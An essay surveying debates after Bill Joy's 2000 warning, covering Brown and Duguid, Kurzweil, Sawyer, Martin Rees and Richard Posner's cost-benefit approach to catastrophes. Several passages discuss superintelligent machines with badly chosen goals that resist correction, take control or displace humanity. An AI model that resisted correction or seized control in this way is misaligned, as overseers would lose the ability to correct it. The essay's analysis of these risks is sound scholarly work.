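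The longer version, *Don't Count Society Out* (Brown and Duguid, 2001), has better evidence. As late as 1974, experts predicted that the United States would have some 4,000 nuclear power plants by the end of the century, but only about 100 were running by then. Genetically modified crops looked unstoppable in the late 1990s, until boycotts, protests and regulators stopped much of the business. The company that licensed StarLink, a modified corn, earned less than $1 million from it, then faced costs of hundreds of millions when the corn got into other crops.

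These examples show that forecasts based on technology alone can fail badly. They are weaker evidence about dangers that people cannot undo. Three Mile Island and Chernobyl turned many people against nuclear power, and the costs of StarLink came after the corn had spread. Society slowed these technologies after something had gone wrong, as it does under ordinary regulation. Joy's central claim about replicators was that it might be too late to act after the first serious accident.

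Brown and Duguid thought worries about robots were premature. Software "bots" were good at gathering and sorting data, which people do badly, but inept at tasks that call for judgment or tact, so they would complement people instead of competing with them. Robots could not learn in any significant way, they argued, and without learning they would have no common sense. Computer science was still almost as far as ever from a machine with the language, learning and social skills of a five-year-old. Robots' greatest handicap was their lack of a social life, since people learn to speak and think by living among others. Brown and Duguid wrote that robots would not threaten society at least until they could do such things as hold a debate, form a choir, survive a committee meeting or pass a law.

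This was a reasonable description of the machines of 2001 but a poor guide to what followed, because language models later learned to converse fluently from text, without growing up among people. The test was also odd, because the robot industries in Moravec's scenario displace people by outbidding them for resources, which they could do without being able to form a choir.

Joy called the move from an intelligent robot to a robot species a "small step". Brown and Duguid accused him of counting "1, 2, 3 . . . a million", as if every step after the first were trivial. They cited a vote at the Humanoids 2000 conference at MIT, where experts rated from zero to five the possibility that robots would eventually displace human beings. Their collective rating was zero. Because the question set no deadline, that rating meant robots would never displace humans, and nothing known about robots in 2000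 could justify so much confidence.

Brown and Duguid had a better argument about self-replicating machines. They expected the first ones to be weak and to work only in specialised environments that people would control. This is a good answer to the fear that robots will suddenly get out of control, but it does not answer Kaczynski's passage, in which people willingly give up control because the machines make better decisions.

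Joy's best reply was that the institutions for making collective decisions could not keep up with technology, which he told Walker was evolving about a thousand times faster than culture. He gave no source for the figure, and it is hard to see how anyone could measure it. Brown and Duguid also objected that the idea treats technology as developing by its own logic, when laws, markets and public opinion affect which technologies people develop.

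Joy and his critics otherwise agreed more than they seemed to. Joy told Walker that society would need new mechanisms, and Brown and Duguid called for "radically new institutions", like the many that Americans founded in the early twentieth century. They described Joy's remedy as principled individuals refusing to do dangerous work, which leaves out the inspections and treaties in his essay. They also warned that an exaggerated fear of technology might persuade people to give up civil liberties, much as Thomas Malthus's exaggerated forecasts about population growth had helped to justify harsh laws against the poor.

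### Kurzweil's narrower relinquishment

Kurzweil, who had done much to alarm Joy, agreed that the dangers were real. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) wrote that he often ended up defending Joy against critics who thought the technologies impossible. He thought they assumed that progress would continue at its current rate, when the rate was doubling about every decade. If so, the twenty-first century would bring some 20,000 years of progress at the current rate. (The ten decades would be worth 20, 40, 80 years and so on, up to 10,240.) This estimate explains why Kurzweil took Joy's dates seriously, though it cannot show that any particular machine is possible.

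Kurzweil objected to Joy's remedy. He argued that giving up a whole field such as nanotechnology would deny treatment to people with cancer and other diseases, and that in a competitive world it would be economic suicide for a company or a nation. It was also impractical, because countless separate projects were making devices smaller, and this general trend led to nanotechnology. A broad ban would drive the work underground and leave it to the least responsible people, such as terrorists. Kurzweil quoted another passage by Kaczynski on the difficulty of separating good technology from bad, a point on which he agreed with Kaczynski, though he agreed with him on little else.

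Kurzweil favoured what he called "fine-grained" relinquishment, and gave two examples. The first was a proposal by Drexler's Foresight Institute that nanotechnologists should not develop machines able to replicate in a natural environment. The second was a ban on replicators that carry their own instructions for replication. In a design by the nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle, called the Broadcast Architecture, each machine would have to get those instructions from a secure central server, so the operators could stop the machines from multiplying by withholding the instructions.

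Joy might have accepted both rules. He wrote of giving up "certain" GNR technologies, although Kurzweil described relinquishment as the "wholesale abandonment" of fields of research. Joy also approved of rice with added vitamin A if its developers took proper care. Kurzweil himself said the two of them disagreed only about the "granularity" of relinquishment, but Joy never said how broad or narrow his version would be. He could have used self-replication as a criterion, as the Foresight guideline did.

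Michael Dertouzos, who directed MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science, doubted that anyone could choose which technologies to forgo. In MIT Technology Review's *Intelligent Machines*, he noted that radar began as a tool of war and became essential to air travel, and that people still could not agree whether cars had been good or bad on balance. This is a strong objection to banning a technology because of a general impression that it will turn out badly, but it is weaker where a mistake would be permanent, since people who cannot predict the result then have a reason to wait. He also had a more specific doubt about robots. According to Foresight Institute's *MIT's Dertouzos replies to Bill Joy*, he wrote that faster chips would not necessarily be smarter, "let alone lead to self-replication". Joy's essay relied heavily on computing power for its date of 2030 and did not answer this objection.

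Kurzweil had more faith in defences than Joy did. His test case was the computer virus, a self-replicating program that people had once feared would destroy computer networks. Antivirus software and other responses had developed along with it, and he put the damage at less than a tenth of one per cent of the benefit from computers and networks. He argued that the response to a lethal replicator would be far more intense. He also wanted regulators and computer-assisted police surveillance, and admitted that these would be hard to reconcile with privacy.

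Joy returned to computer viruses in an interview, *Hope Is a Lousy Defense* (Reiss 2003). He said people were just lucky that nobody had sent round a virus that erased disk drives. In fact, the CIH virus had overwritten data on a great many disks in 1999. Computing recovered, which favours Kurzweil, but people could replace the disks and restore the data from copies. They could not restore the biosphere that way.

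Kurzweil had very little to offer on intelligent machines. He asked who could say that robots cleverer than people would "remain reliably friendly to mere humans", then moved on. All his examples of narrow relinquishment come from nanotechnology, and they would not work on the robots Joy described. A simple replicator can do nothing without instructions, but a robot able to design its own successor could write them itself.

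The two men debated their disagreement on tour. Frodeman, in *Transhumanism, Nature, and the Ends of Science*, recalls a conference in 2002 at which Kurzweil told him that the benefits of technology would outweigh any harm by 1,000 or 10,000 to one. When Frodeman asked what would happen if the one harm was human extinction, Kurzweil looked at him for a moment and walked away.

### Robert Sawyer's case for stopping only AI

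Most of Joy's critics defended research on all three technologies. The Canadian novelist Robert J. Sawyer, writing in The Globe and Mail (2000) in the week the essay came out, defended genetics and nanotechnology but agreed with Joy about AI. He thought it unconscionable to tell a boy with leukaemia that genetic research would stop. He argued that nanotechnology might provide everyone with food, shelter and medicine, and that someone would smuggle it out of the laboratory in any case. He wrote that machines more intelligent than people would have no reason to remain their slaves and would not share their aim of improving the human condition.

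This comes close to the question of goals, which Joy had missed. Sawyer assumed that a thinking machine would have its own purposes and did not consider whether its designers could choose them. If they could not, his position would be more consistent than Joy's, because AI would be the only one of the three technologies whose products might oppose their makers.

Sawyer also thought intelligence could arise spontaneously in any sufficiently complex system, perhaps one built for another purpose, such as the World Wide Web. If so, his proposed ban on AI research would not prevent AI. Governments would have to limit the size of computer networks, which Sawyer did not propose. Joy would have had the same difficulty, since he worried that his own work on computing might help somebody else build the robots.

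### Joy's later remedies, 2000 to 2004

Joy doubted from the beginning that his advice would work. The week before the essay appeared, he told Markoff he doubted that anyone could restrain commercial development. In April he told Salon that society would have to restrict people's actions, the information or the tools, but that any action was a very long way off. At Harvard in May he stopped short of proposing a body to oversee technology, according to Castillo's *Chief Sun Scientist Worries About Technology's Effects*. He did say that the law would need to distinguish more precisely between speech and a weapon once computer code could be a weapon, and that this might require amending the Constitution. By October he was giving at least one talk a week, but Dixon (2000), in *Manifest Technology*, still found little practical advice in his argument beyond relinquishment.

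Billings (2001), in *Re: Bill Joy again*, copied a Mercury News report of a speech Joy gave in San Francisco that February to a mailing list. Joy suggested in the speech that science should perhaps stop manipulating genes, even if gene therapy might save a child from incurable cancer. Kurzweil had believed that most people would reject relinquishment that broad, though he knew of a movement in favour of it.

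By December 2003 Joy had left Sun. He told Reiss that he stood by everything in the essay, but he had changed his mind about who should act. The essay had called for inspections on an enormous scale. Now he said he did not want the government to do it, that centralised strategies did not work, and that scientific communities would have to police themselves, with an oath and with international organisations promoting ethical conduct. He worried that governments would use terrorism to justify a police state. This brought him closer to More, who feared coercion, but it left relinquishment without any obvious means of enforcement.

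When Reiss asked what would make scientists accept restrictions, Joy answered, "Catastrophe." He expected no serious discussion until there was a very big accident, and perhaps not even then. He may have been right about how people would behave, but by his own argument of 2000, a discussion that began after such an accident would come too late. He also said that the "good guys" needed a head start, which sounds more like a race between attack and defence than giving up dangerous research.

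Joy had written two book manuscripts since the essay and published neither. The first was a wake-up call, which he thought nobody needed after the attacks of September 11, 2001. The second proposed remedies that did not satisfy him. "You don't get two shots at something like this," he said, so he was holding off.

Joy made two new proposals the next year. Foresight Institute's *Bill Joy in NYT* reports that he told *The New York Times Magazine* that companies doing research their peers considered risky should have to insure against catastrophe, and that guilds of scientists should be able to keep dangerous knowledge secret. He put the probability of a "civilization changing event" as high as 50 percent.

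Compulsory insurance improves on liability because the company pays before an accident, while it can still decide not to go ahead. But an insurer could not pay for the loss of the biosphere either. If insurers charged the full price of that risk, nobody could afford the research, which would amount to a ban. A policy that excluded it would cover only smaller accidents. In Joy's example, a guild could refuse to release the genome of the plague, but he did not say what a guild of robot builders would keep secret.

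## Martin Rees's book of 2003: superintelligent machines among other threats

Rees shared Joy's fear that one disturbed person might soon be able to do as much harm as an army. He disagreed with Joy about the remedy and wrote much less about robots.

*Our Final Century* grew out of notes for lectures and articles. In Vision's *Our Fragile Future*, an interview about the book, Rees said that he was not an expert in many of the sciences involved and had tried to quote people who were. He could turn to the American National Academy of Sciences on germ weapons, as he did in a lecture the following year, but the best-known writers on superintelligent machines included Vinge and Kurzweil, whose judgement he did not trust.

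### The "last invention"

Intelligent machines first appear in the prologue, which the bookseller eCampus reprints. Rees writes there that engineered viruses could wipe out populations and that new drugs may change human character. He adds that "we may even one day be threatened" by nanomachines that replicate catastrophically, or by superintelligent computers. He gives no date for superintelligent computers beyond "one day", but he puts rough dates on some of the other dangers. He thinks that, perhaps within a decade, some individuals will be able to cause events as bad as the worst terrorist attacks, and that later in the century scientists might be able to build a non-nuclear doomsday machine.

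The chapter "Technology Shock" opens with two sentences set apart from the text. The first is about science altering human beings, and the second reads, "A superintelligent machine could be the last invention humans ever make." In Good's version it was the last invention people would *need* to make, provided it was docile. Rees's sentence omits both the proviso and the word "need". It could mean that machines would do all the inventing from then on, or that nobody would be left to invent anything.

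Rees described the idea more fully in *Science in a Complex World*, a lecture he gave at London's Guildhall in June 2004. He said that some futurologists expected computers to become more intelligent than people. Those computers would then "take over and invent still more intelligent machines", and would make the scientific discoveries that people make now. This is Good's intelligence explosion, which Joy had left out of his essay. But Rees did not say what would happen to people afterwards, except that they would no longer do science. The prologue does not explain how a superintelligent computer would threaten anyone either. Joy's essay is more useful on this point.

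Rees would not put a date on any of it. He predicted trends only to about 2020, mostly smaller circuits and elaborate virtual reality. He remarked that a powerful computer of 2004 had about the processing power of an insect's brain. That comparison need not imply doubt, since Moravec had started from a comparison with a guppy in 2000 and still expected machines to match people within decades.

### Why Rees listed a risk whose prophets he doubted

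The evidence for what the book says about those prophets is second-hand. According to Burden, Rees placed Vinge and Kurzweil "at the very edge (or even beyond) the visionary fringe". He later compared belief in the singularity to belief in the Rapture, when some Christians expect God to take the faithful up to heaven. A hostile note on the website Fourmilab (2003) complains that Rees labelled Kurzweil a "guru". In the Guildhall lecture, Rees called such people "rather flaky futurologists", usually found in California.

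The comparison with the Rapture is a joke about the believers and doesn't settle whether a machine could design a better machine. Rees seems to have known this. In the lecture, he said of the singularity, "That's probably science fiction, but I think we can't be absolutely sure."

His reason was the poor record of forecasts. Ernest Rutherford, the greatest nuclear physicist of his time, dismissed nuclear energy as moonshine in the 1930s. In 1930 Lord Birkenhead, a former Lord Chancellor, imagined that people would rear embryos in flasks a century later, but he could not imagine a woman as a political leader. A popular science magazine of the 1920s showed future aeroplanes with wings stacked like a Venetian blind, since two wings had proved better than one. The magazine's mistake is a reason to distrust extending a curve, as Kurzweil did with computing power, and Rutherford's is an equally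 strong reason not to be sure that superintelligent machines will never come. Rees could therefore consistently include them on his list and think very little of the people who gave a date for their arrival.

Rees then did little with the item, which is harder to justify. In the lecture he defined the seriousness of a threat as its consequence multiplied by its probability. *End of the world?*, Robert Park's review of the book in Issues in Science and Technology, describes Rees making the same calculation, which he called "Pascal's wager", for nanomachines that turn the world into "grey goo". The chance of this is very small, but it might kill the entire population.

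If Rees had applied this to computers and given superintelligent machines one chance in a thousand of killing everyone during the century, the expected loss would have been 6.3 million lives, since the world had about 6.3 billion people in 2003. He was publicly betting at the time that a germ released by accident or design would kill a million people by 2020. By his rule, a danger that was "probably science fiction" could still be several times as serious as the one he worried about most.

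One possible objection to this arithmetic is that multiplying by the whole human race makes any imagined disaster look urgent. Park pointed out that anyone who tries hard enough can imagine a way for almost any experiment to end in disaster. A sensible person therefore wants some evidence before doing the multiplication. But Rees was willing to do it for grey goo, for which the evidence was no better. With particle accelerators, he had a particular experiment and a particular group of people who had to decide whether to go ahead. He had neither with computers, because nobody in 2003 was about to switch on a superintelligent machine.

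### Germs, accidents and particle accelerators

The book's contents list gives a fair idea of its priorities. No chapter title mentions machines, robots or computers. Of the 188 pages before the notes, "Technology Shock" takes up 16, divided between machines and the alteration of human beings. The chapters on terror and error after 2000 and on extreme risks have 20 pages each. Rees also gives a chapter to environmental damage and a shorter one to asteroids.

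Turney (2003), in *Our Final Century by Martin Rees*, a review for *The Independent*, thought that "bio-error or bio-terror" alarmed Rees most, because engineered viruses were closer to reality than the other threats he feared. Rees had bet $1,000 that such a disaster would happen, and hoped to lose. *Worst possible scenarios* (King, 2003) retells Rees's story of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, whose members went to Africa in the 1990s to look for the Ebola virus and failed to find it. A later cult might be able to order the ingredients over the internet.

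Rees's argument here depends on how many people could cause a catastrophe. In the prologue he imagined millions of people, each independently able to set off a doomsday machine, so that one person's error or irrational act could kill everyone. If a million people had such a button, and each had a one in a million chance of pressing it in a given year, the chance that at least one of them would press it that year would be 63 per cent. Rees thought such an unstable situation might never arise, because lesser disasters would come first. He thought a single misfit with the mindset of someone who designs computer viruses could cause one of these lesser disasters without an organised network.

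The danger with a virus is that someone evil or careless might release it. Runaway AI is a different danger, because a superintelligent machine with the wrong goal could do terrible harm even if the person who switched it on was careful and kind. Rees mainly asked who would get hold of a new technology, which left little room for a machine that is dangerous in anyone's hands.

The machines are also missing from *A planet on the brink of oblivion* (Rees, 2003), a short version of the prologue that Rees wrote for *The Times Higher Education Supplement* two weeks before the book came out. The article repeats the sentence about engineered viruses and changes to human character almost word for word, but leaves off the end, which mentions nanomachines and superintelligent computers. An editor may have made the cut. The article warns of "bio" and "cyber" threats from embittered loners, but not that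 computers themselves might be a danger.

Reviewers gave the machines as little attention. Turney listed super-intelligent robots in one sentence, between nanotechnology and environmental disasters, and went on to biology. Park mentioned superintelligent computers once, then wrote several paragraphs on grey goo and on Brookhaven National Laboratory's heavy-ion collider, which some physicists had feared might destroy the Earth or even the universe. Tickell (2003), in *A darker future for our pale blue dot*, sorted the book's threats into those from governments, terrorists and scientists who make mistakes, and left out robots. King's review mentions self-replicating nanobots but not AI. Bible Study Tools' *Fear, Apocalypse* retells a Reuters story and includes "rogue machines" among Rees's biggest threats, though the phrase may well refer to the "rogue nanomachines" of the prologue.

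None of these reviewers argued that superintelligent machines were impossible, or that Rees should have made more of them. Joy's essay had provoked that argument three years earlier, and Rees's book did not revive it. Park's case against grey goo comes closest to a relevant objection. He wrote that bacteria are tiny machines that turn their surroundings into copies of themselves, and that they have not consumed the Earth because they run out of food and can't go elsewhere to find more. This is a good reason to worry less about simple replicators, but it doesn't apply to a machine cleverer than people, which could go elsewhere to look for what it needed.

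### What the 50 per cent refers to

In the book's most famous sentence, which is in the prologue, Rees gave "our present civilisation on Earth" at best an even chance of lasting until 2100.

Many readers took Rees's odds to be about extinction. In *Prophet of doom?*, a BBC profile, Andrew Walker reported that the human race had only a 50/50 chance of surviving another century, and King wrote the same. The publishers had encouraged this reading. The British edition was subtitled *The 50/50 Threat to Humanity's Survival*, and its publisher had removed the question mark that Rees wanted at the end of the title. Turney and Tickell reported the odds correctly, as did Wakefield (2004) in *Doom and Gloom by 2100*, a *Scientific American* profile.

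In the interview with Vision, Rees said he meant a 50 per cent chance that civilisation would suffer a setback as bad as a catastrophic nuclear war, and that he thought it unlikely "that everyone is going to be wiped out". He said much the same in a talk that New Statesman (2014) published a decade later. The prologue supports this reading, because Rees writes there that society may corrode and regress, and then separately mentions a longer-term risk to humanity itself. Such a setback would still be enormous, since he reckoned in the Guildhall lecture that an all-out nuclear war would have killed a billion people.

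Rees's figure is a judgement, although Wakefield's headline has him "calculate" it. Turney called it "pretty much guesswork", but it is less extravagant than it looks. A constant risk of 0.7 per cent a year adds up to about 50 per cent between 2003 and 2100. Rees notes in the prologue that some experts put the total risk of Armageddon during the Cold War as high as 50 per cent. Over forty years, that comes to about 1.7 per cent a year. In the lecture he mentioned a lower estimate of about 20 per cent, which he associated with Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary during the Cuban missile crisis. That comes to nearly 0.6 per cent a year. Rees was in effect saying that the new century would be about as dangerous, year for year, as the Cold War had been. Tickell had more faith in human ingenuity and doubted the odds, but offered no figure of his own.

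None of this gives a probability for runaway AI. Rees's single figure covers every danger, including nuclear war, and he might have arrived at the same number without superintelligent computers on the list. The figure is also for a setback, and people can rebuild after even a dreadful one. They might not be able to rebuild if a machine had taken control and could prevent anyone from correcting it. That outcome belongs with the longer-term risk to humanity, for which the prologue gives no odds.

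### Rees on Joy's relinquishment

Rees treated Joy more respectfully than he did Kurzweil. According to Fourmilab's note, again a second-hand source for the book, Rees introduced Joy as a co-founder of Sun and the inventor of Java, which overstated Joy's part in Java. In the lecture, Rees recalled that *The Times* had likened Joy's essay to the 1940 memorandum in which the physicists Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls alerted the British government to the possibility of an atomic bomb.

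But he thought that Joy was worried about the wrong things. Computers taking over still seemed to him "rather like science fiction", and so did the other remote threats in the essay. He also thought Joy's remedy "doesn't make sense". He described it as "fine-grained relinquishment", meaning that scientists would give up the dangerous research and continue with the rest. (The phrase was in fact Kurzweil's, for his own alternative to Joy's proposal.)

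Rees objected that nobody can tell in advance which research is dangerous. The inventors of the laser did not foresee that surgeons would use it to repair detached retinas, and the physicist who discovered X-rays was not looking for a way to see through flesh. The same discovery usually has good and bad uses, so people can't refuse the risks without refusing the benefits. He added that many people had died when early steam boilers exploded, and that operations that later became routine had often killed patients.

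The boiler explosions Rees cites are a poor precedent for the dangers in his book, because each one killed only the people nearby, and engineers then built safer boilers.

Rees also thought that restrictions would fail. Universe Today's *Book Review* reports his view that for every country that banned genetic research, another would be happy to support it. In the lecture he said that even if all governments agreed to regulate some branch of science, the rules might be as hard to enforce as the drug laws. This is a milder form of Vinge's argument about competition, and Rees drew a milder conclusion from it. Drug laws make drugs scarcer and more expensive even though they do not abolish them, and he never suggested repealing rules on dangerous pathogens just because some people would break them.

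A few minutes after dismissing relinquishment, Rees told the same audience that scientists should forgo some experiments. He supported applying the precautionary principle to experiments that create conditions with no precedent in nature, that could release a dangerous pathogen, or that have even a small chance of causing a global catastrophe. This looks like a contradiction, because he was now sorting dangerous science from safe science himself.

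Rees seems to have distinguished the danger of doing an experiment from the danger of what others later do with the result. Nobody could have predicted the uses of the laser, but physicists can estimate whether a collider will destroy the Earth before they turn it on. Precaution suits questions about the experiment itself. Rees thought Joy was trying to answer the other kind, about how results would later be used.

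AI research involves both. A paper on machine learning is like the laser, since its uses aren't fixed in advance and most of them may be good. Switching on a machine that can redesign itself is more like turning on the collider. It would certainly create conditions with no precedent in nature, and the danger would come from the act itself, even if nobody meant harm. Under Rees's principle, most AI research could therefore continue, but it would have to stop at the point where the hospital machine in the earlier example gets permission to rewrite its own software. Rees did not draw this conclusion. It would have given him a more precise proposal for AI than Joy's, though he would still have needed a way to recognise that point when it came.

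### Which of Rees's remedies fit machines

Several reviewers thought the book offered too few solutions. Turney found little beyond two suggestions: that societies should narrow the gap between rich and poor, and that people should prepare to tolerate a kind of surveillance previously imposed only by police states. The reviewer for Universe Today wanted a longer book with more on policy.

Both remedies Turney describes are aimed at the lone fanatic. A fairer society might produce fewer embittered people, and surveillance might catch the rest. Neither would have much effect on a machine with a badly chosen goal. Surveillance could reveal who was building very powerful computers, if the authorities knew what to look for. But the builders of a machine with a bad goal might have nothing to hide, and inspectors could watch everything they did without seeing anything wrong.

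Rees put more emphasis on the conscience of scientists. His models were the physicists who had built the atomic bomb at Los Alamos and then campaigned for arms control for the rest of their lives, above all Joseph Rotblat. He compared scientists to the parents of teenagers, who usually can't control what their children do but ought to care about it. He wanted people in other fields, including computer experts, to follow Rotblat's example. He said academics and independent entrepreneurs had a special duty because they were freer to speak than employees of companies or governments.

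This could apply to AI, and it requires little effort. But the example is weak, because Rotblat and his colleagues began campaigning when they knew what the bomb could do, and most of them only after it had destroyed two cities. Computer scientists who waited for such a clear demonstration might be too late if the machine resisted correction. To act in time, they would have to rely on an argument that Rees himself did not find very convincing in 2003.

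He also wanted the public to have a say in which research to support, and hoped that money and talent would move towards the sciences with the most promise and the least risk. He thought that clean energy and the study of biodiversity deserved more of both. Rees told Vision that the most rapidly developing technologies, miniaturisation and information technology, were "benign" because they let people live better without using more raw materials. He was right about the materials, but Moravec and Kurzweil were counting on faster and smaller computers, so a policy of favouring the technologies he considered benign would probably have brought superintelligent machines closer.

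The reviewer for Universe Today took human spaceflight to be the only hope that Rees offered. In the lecture, however, Rees said that space was no solution to the Earth's problems, because "we can't all emigrate there". The two views are compatible, because a colony might allow the species to outlast a disaster on Earth even though it would not rescue the people left behind, which was also Joy's objection. Rees expected the pioneers to be privately funded adventurers who accepted that they might not return.

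Distance would protect a colony on Mars from a plague, but it would be much less use against a hostile intelligent machine, which would find the journey easier than the colonists had. Rees argued in the same lecture that computers and robots could do practical work in space better and far more cheaply than astronauts, and that the case for sending people weakened with every advance in robotics.

### The absence of machine goals

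In these sources, Rees shows no sign of having considered whether people could choose a superintelligent machine's goals. He does not raise the question in the prologue, the April 2003 article, the interview or the Guildhall lecture. None of the reviewers reports a discussion of it in the book, and Burden, whose subject is the history of this problem, credits Rees only with scepticism. Rees's remedies do not include pre-emptive design. Neither did Joy's, although Joy had written out Asimov's laws in a footnote.

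The omission affects more than his remedies, because Rees thought more was at stake than the survival of human beings in their present form. In *Our final hour*, the American edition, Rees (2003) recalls the first creatures that crawled onto dry land more than three hundred million years ago. They may have been unattractive brutes, he writes, but if something had "clobbered" them, the later evolution of land animals would have been in danger. Similarly, a catastrophe in this century could destroy an immense "post-human potential". In the prologue he lists machines among the means by which life from Earth might one day spread across the galaxy.

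On that view a superintelligent machine might be the catastrophe, or it might be the descendant that makes the whole story worthwhile. Moravec was sure it would be a descendant, and Joy was sure it would not. Rees contrasts a future full of "ever more complex and subtle forms of life" with one that contains only "base matter", and a machine could bring about either, depending on its goals. In a reply to Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), Rees wrote that few people doubted machines would overtake more and more human abilities, and that the disagreement was mainly about how soon.

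## Richard Posner's book of 2004: superintelligent robots and cost-benefit analysis

Joy and Rees hoped that scientists' consciences would provide some protection, but Posner expected much less from them. "Social control of science cannot be left to the scientists," he wrote, in a line Hemel quoted in *The End of the World As We Know It*, in *The Harvard Crimson*. Posner thought cost-benefit analysis could be applied even to the end of the world. He wanted people to estimate what each catastrophe would cost, multiply that by its probability, and compare the result with the cost of preventing it.

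Rosen (2004) writes in *Risky Business*, a review for *Slate*, that Posner was inspired by Margaret Atwood's novel *Oryx and Crake*, in which humanity dies out in a world of bioterrorism and uncontrolled technology. In the four chapters of *Catastrophe*, Posner (2004) describes the dangers, explains why so little is being done about them, shows how to evaluate them and proposes remedies. Superintelligent robots appear in the first chapter, but he did not choose them for the calculations in the third.

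### Salmon, chess and *The Matrix*

Posner warned that superintelligent robots "may kill us, put us in zoos, or enslave us", perhaps using mind control to prevent revolt, as in the film *The Matrix*. The most detailed account of his reasoning, in the review *Anti-Prognostication* (Stone 2005, *University of Miami Law Review*), consists mainly of two comparisons.

The first comparison is with genetically modified salmon, which might escape from a farm and outcompete the native salmon. Posner thought robots might one day outcompete people in the same way. As in Moravec's story about the marsupials, the robots would not need to be hostile.

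The second comparison is with chess. Posner observed that chess is modelled on war and that computers had become very good at it, so robots "several generations from now may be able to beat any nation in a war". He admitted that chess has a limited number of moves and no shortage of resources. Stone added that both chess players can see the whole board, whereas generals have to guess, and suggested poker as a better model because poker programs were still far behind human experts. (A program beat leading professionals at two-player no-limit poker in 2017, so this reassurance lasted about twelve years.)

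Both comparisons describe what robots could do without explaining why they would want to do it, and the three fates in Posner's warning would need different motives. A robot might kill people because they were in its way. It would put them in a zoo only if it wanted to keep some, and would enslave them only if they were useful, which is hard to imagine if the robot does everything better. In *The Matrix* the machines use human bodies as a source of power, although a human body gives out less energy than its food contains. The reviews that describe the passage mention no argument about hostile or friendly motives, so they give no sign that Posner considered whether designers could choose a robot's motives.

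The reviews mention no date either, beyond "several generations", which might mean generations of people or of robots. Posner thought the obstacle to matching the human brain was "not the hardware but software". This was an improvement on Joy, who had relied on computing power for his date of 2030. Stone replied that the software might be closer than Posner supposed, and cited Alan Turing and Moravec. But Moravec is poor support for a claim about software, because he had derived his dates from a calculation about hardware.

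If software is the obstacle, the date becomes harder to predict, because it depends on undiscovered ideas rather than on computing power, whose growth chip makers could chart. Posner nevertheless set aside attacks by superintelligent machines on the grounds that they would need decades of scientific advance to become a real threat, according to *The Big One*, Parson's (2007) long review for the *Journal of Economic Literature*.

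He treated grey goo similarly, arguing that nanotechnology was so far off that people would have time to learn about the danger and respond. Ordinary regulation relies on the same reasoning, and both fail if the first dangerous machine resists correction. Posner did not think distance was a reason to do nothing. In his last chapter, *How to reduce the catastrophic risks*, he wrote that the total risk would be greater several decades later, "so there is time to prepare", but that "we must begin".

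Stone's page references give a rough idea of the space each danger received. In a text of 265 pages, Stone cites two on robots (41 and 42), about a dozen on asteroids, nearly twenty on particle accelerators and more than twenty on global warming. Bioterrorism was the fourth danger for which Posner worked out a policy, and it led him into a long argument about civil liberties. Parson also found a detailed and affectionate account of *The Matrix* in the early chapters, so the film may have received more space than the danger it illustrated. In *Catastrophe*, a review on the Bayesian Investor Blog, Peter (2005) was disappointed that AI got so little attention. For a later lecture Posner based on the book, Resources for the Future's *Environmental Catastrophe and Cost-Benefit Analysis* announced asteroids and abrupt warming, not AI, as the examples.

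### Becoming "near-gods"

Machines are also relevant to the book's discussion of the benefits of science. The economist David Friedman had suggested that rapid scientific progress in the twenty-first century might turn people into more or less immortal "near-gods". If so, the benefits of research could be as enormous as the losses from a catastrophe, and a calculation that counted only the losses would be lopsided.

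Posner answered that this was "rather a dubious plus", and certainly a smaller benefit than extinction was a harm. He thought the change might itself count as a form of extinction, because a person and a near-god would have so little in common. He wrote that people think of early hominids "as having become extinct rather than as having become us".

Joy had said much the same about people who copied their minds into machines, but offered little argument for it. Posner's example is better. Rees had written about the first animals on land, which mattered because of what descended from them. Posner described a similar line of descent but emphasised the ancestors who were gone.

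It is less clear that the hominids lost anything by having descendants unlike themselves. No generation of them had to die early for the next one to be a little different. A robot that killed everybody would cause six billion premature deaths, while a slow improvement of human beings might cause none. Posner values a life by what people will pay to avoid a risk of death. By that method, the second case would count as no loss unless people would also pay to keep their descendants human. Perhaps they would, but Posner would have had to measure that preference separately.

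### The price of extinction

Economists usually work out the value of a life from the risks that people accept for money. If 1,000 workers each demand an extra $7,000 to take a job with a one-in-1,000 chance of death, they receive $7 million in total and on average one of them dies, so the value of a life is $7 million. Posner reported that most studies gave values between $4 million and $9 million.

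He then reduced this figure to $50,000 for the least likely catastrophes, for two reasons. The studies came from rich countries, and people in poor countries have less to spend on safety. The risks in the studies were also much larger than the chance of human extinction, and Posner thought that people would pay almost nothing to avoid a very tiny risk. He used Russian roulette to show that the price people put on a risk is not proportional to its size. Most people would want far more than 167 times $7,000 to accept a one-in-six chance of death, and he argued that proportionality also fails for very small risks.

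Posner doubled the world's population of about six billion as a crude allowance for future generations. He did not count every possible descendant equally, because that would require the living to give up nearly everything. Twelve billion lives at $50,000 each come to $600 trillion, which he took as a conservative estimate of the cost of human extinction.

The $50,000 value of a life is the weakest number in the calculation. Hemel reports that the philosopher Peter Singer called Posner's reasoning about it "bizarre", but Hemel found it fairly intuitive, since everyone at some point stops paying for a slightly better seat belt. Parson noticed that Posner had discounted small risks twice. Someone who values life at $7 million will already pay only 70 cents to avoid a one-in-10-million chance of death, because the chance is so small. At $50,000, the same person would pay half a cent. Parson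 also pointed out that people tend to exaggerate small risks that are unfamiliar, dreaded or beyond their control, and the risk of robots enslaving humanity seems to be all three.

Hemel is probably right about how a person buys a seat belt, but a government deciding for everybody faces a different problem. A one-in-10-million annual chance of killing six billion people means an average of 600 deaths a year. A government that spent $7 million to save a life on the roads would value those deaths at $4.2 billion a year. Posner's method gives $60 million, even after he doubles the population.

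Strangely, the reduction also makes the death of a quarter of humanity cost more than the death of everyone. Posner considered an asteroid that would kill 1.5 billion people, with a probability of one in 250,000 a year. Because this was more likely than human extinction by a particle accelerator, he valued each life at $2 million, for a total of $3 quadrillion, which is five times his figure for extinction.

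### The collider on Long Island

Posner's main example was the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven, which smashes gold nuclei together. Quarks from a collision might conceivably reassemble into a "strangelet", a compressed object that would convert whatever it touched into more of itself. The Earth would become a dense sphere about 100 metres across. Posner quoted Rees's description of this.

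According to Stone's account of the calculation, the collider cost $600 million to build and about $130 million a year to run, and Posner expected it to run for ten years. He used a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, which brings the running costs to $1.1 billion and the total to $1.7 billion. He put the benefits of the research at $250 million a year, or $2.1 billion after discounting. Without any risk of disaster, the collider would be worth $400 million more than it costs.

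Posner next assumed, for the sake of argument, that the collider had a one-in-10-million chance of destroying the Earth in any year. Multiplying this by $600 trillion gives an expected loss of $60 million a year, or about $500 million over ten years. This raises the total cost to $2.2 billion, which is $100 million more than the collider is worth. Posner concluded that it should close, at least for a time.

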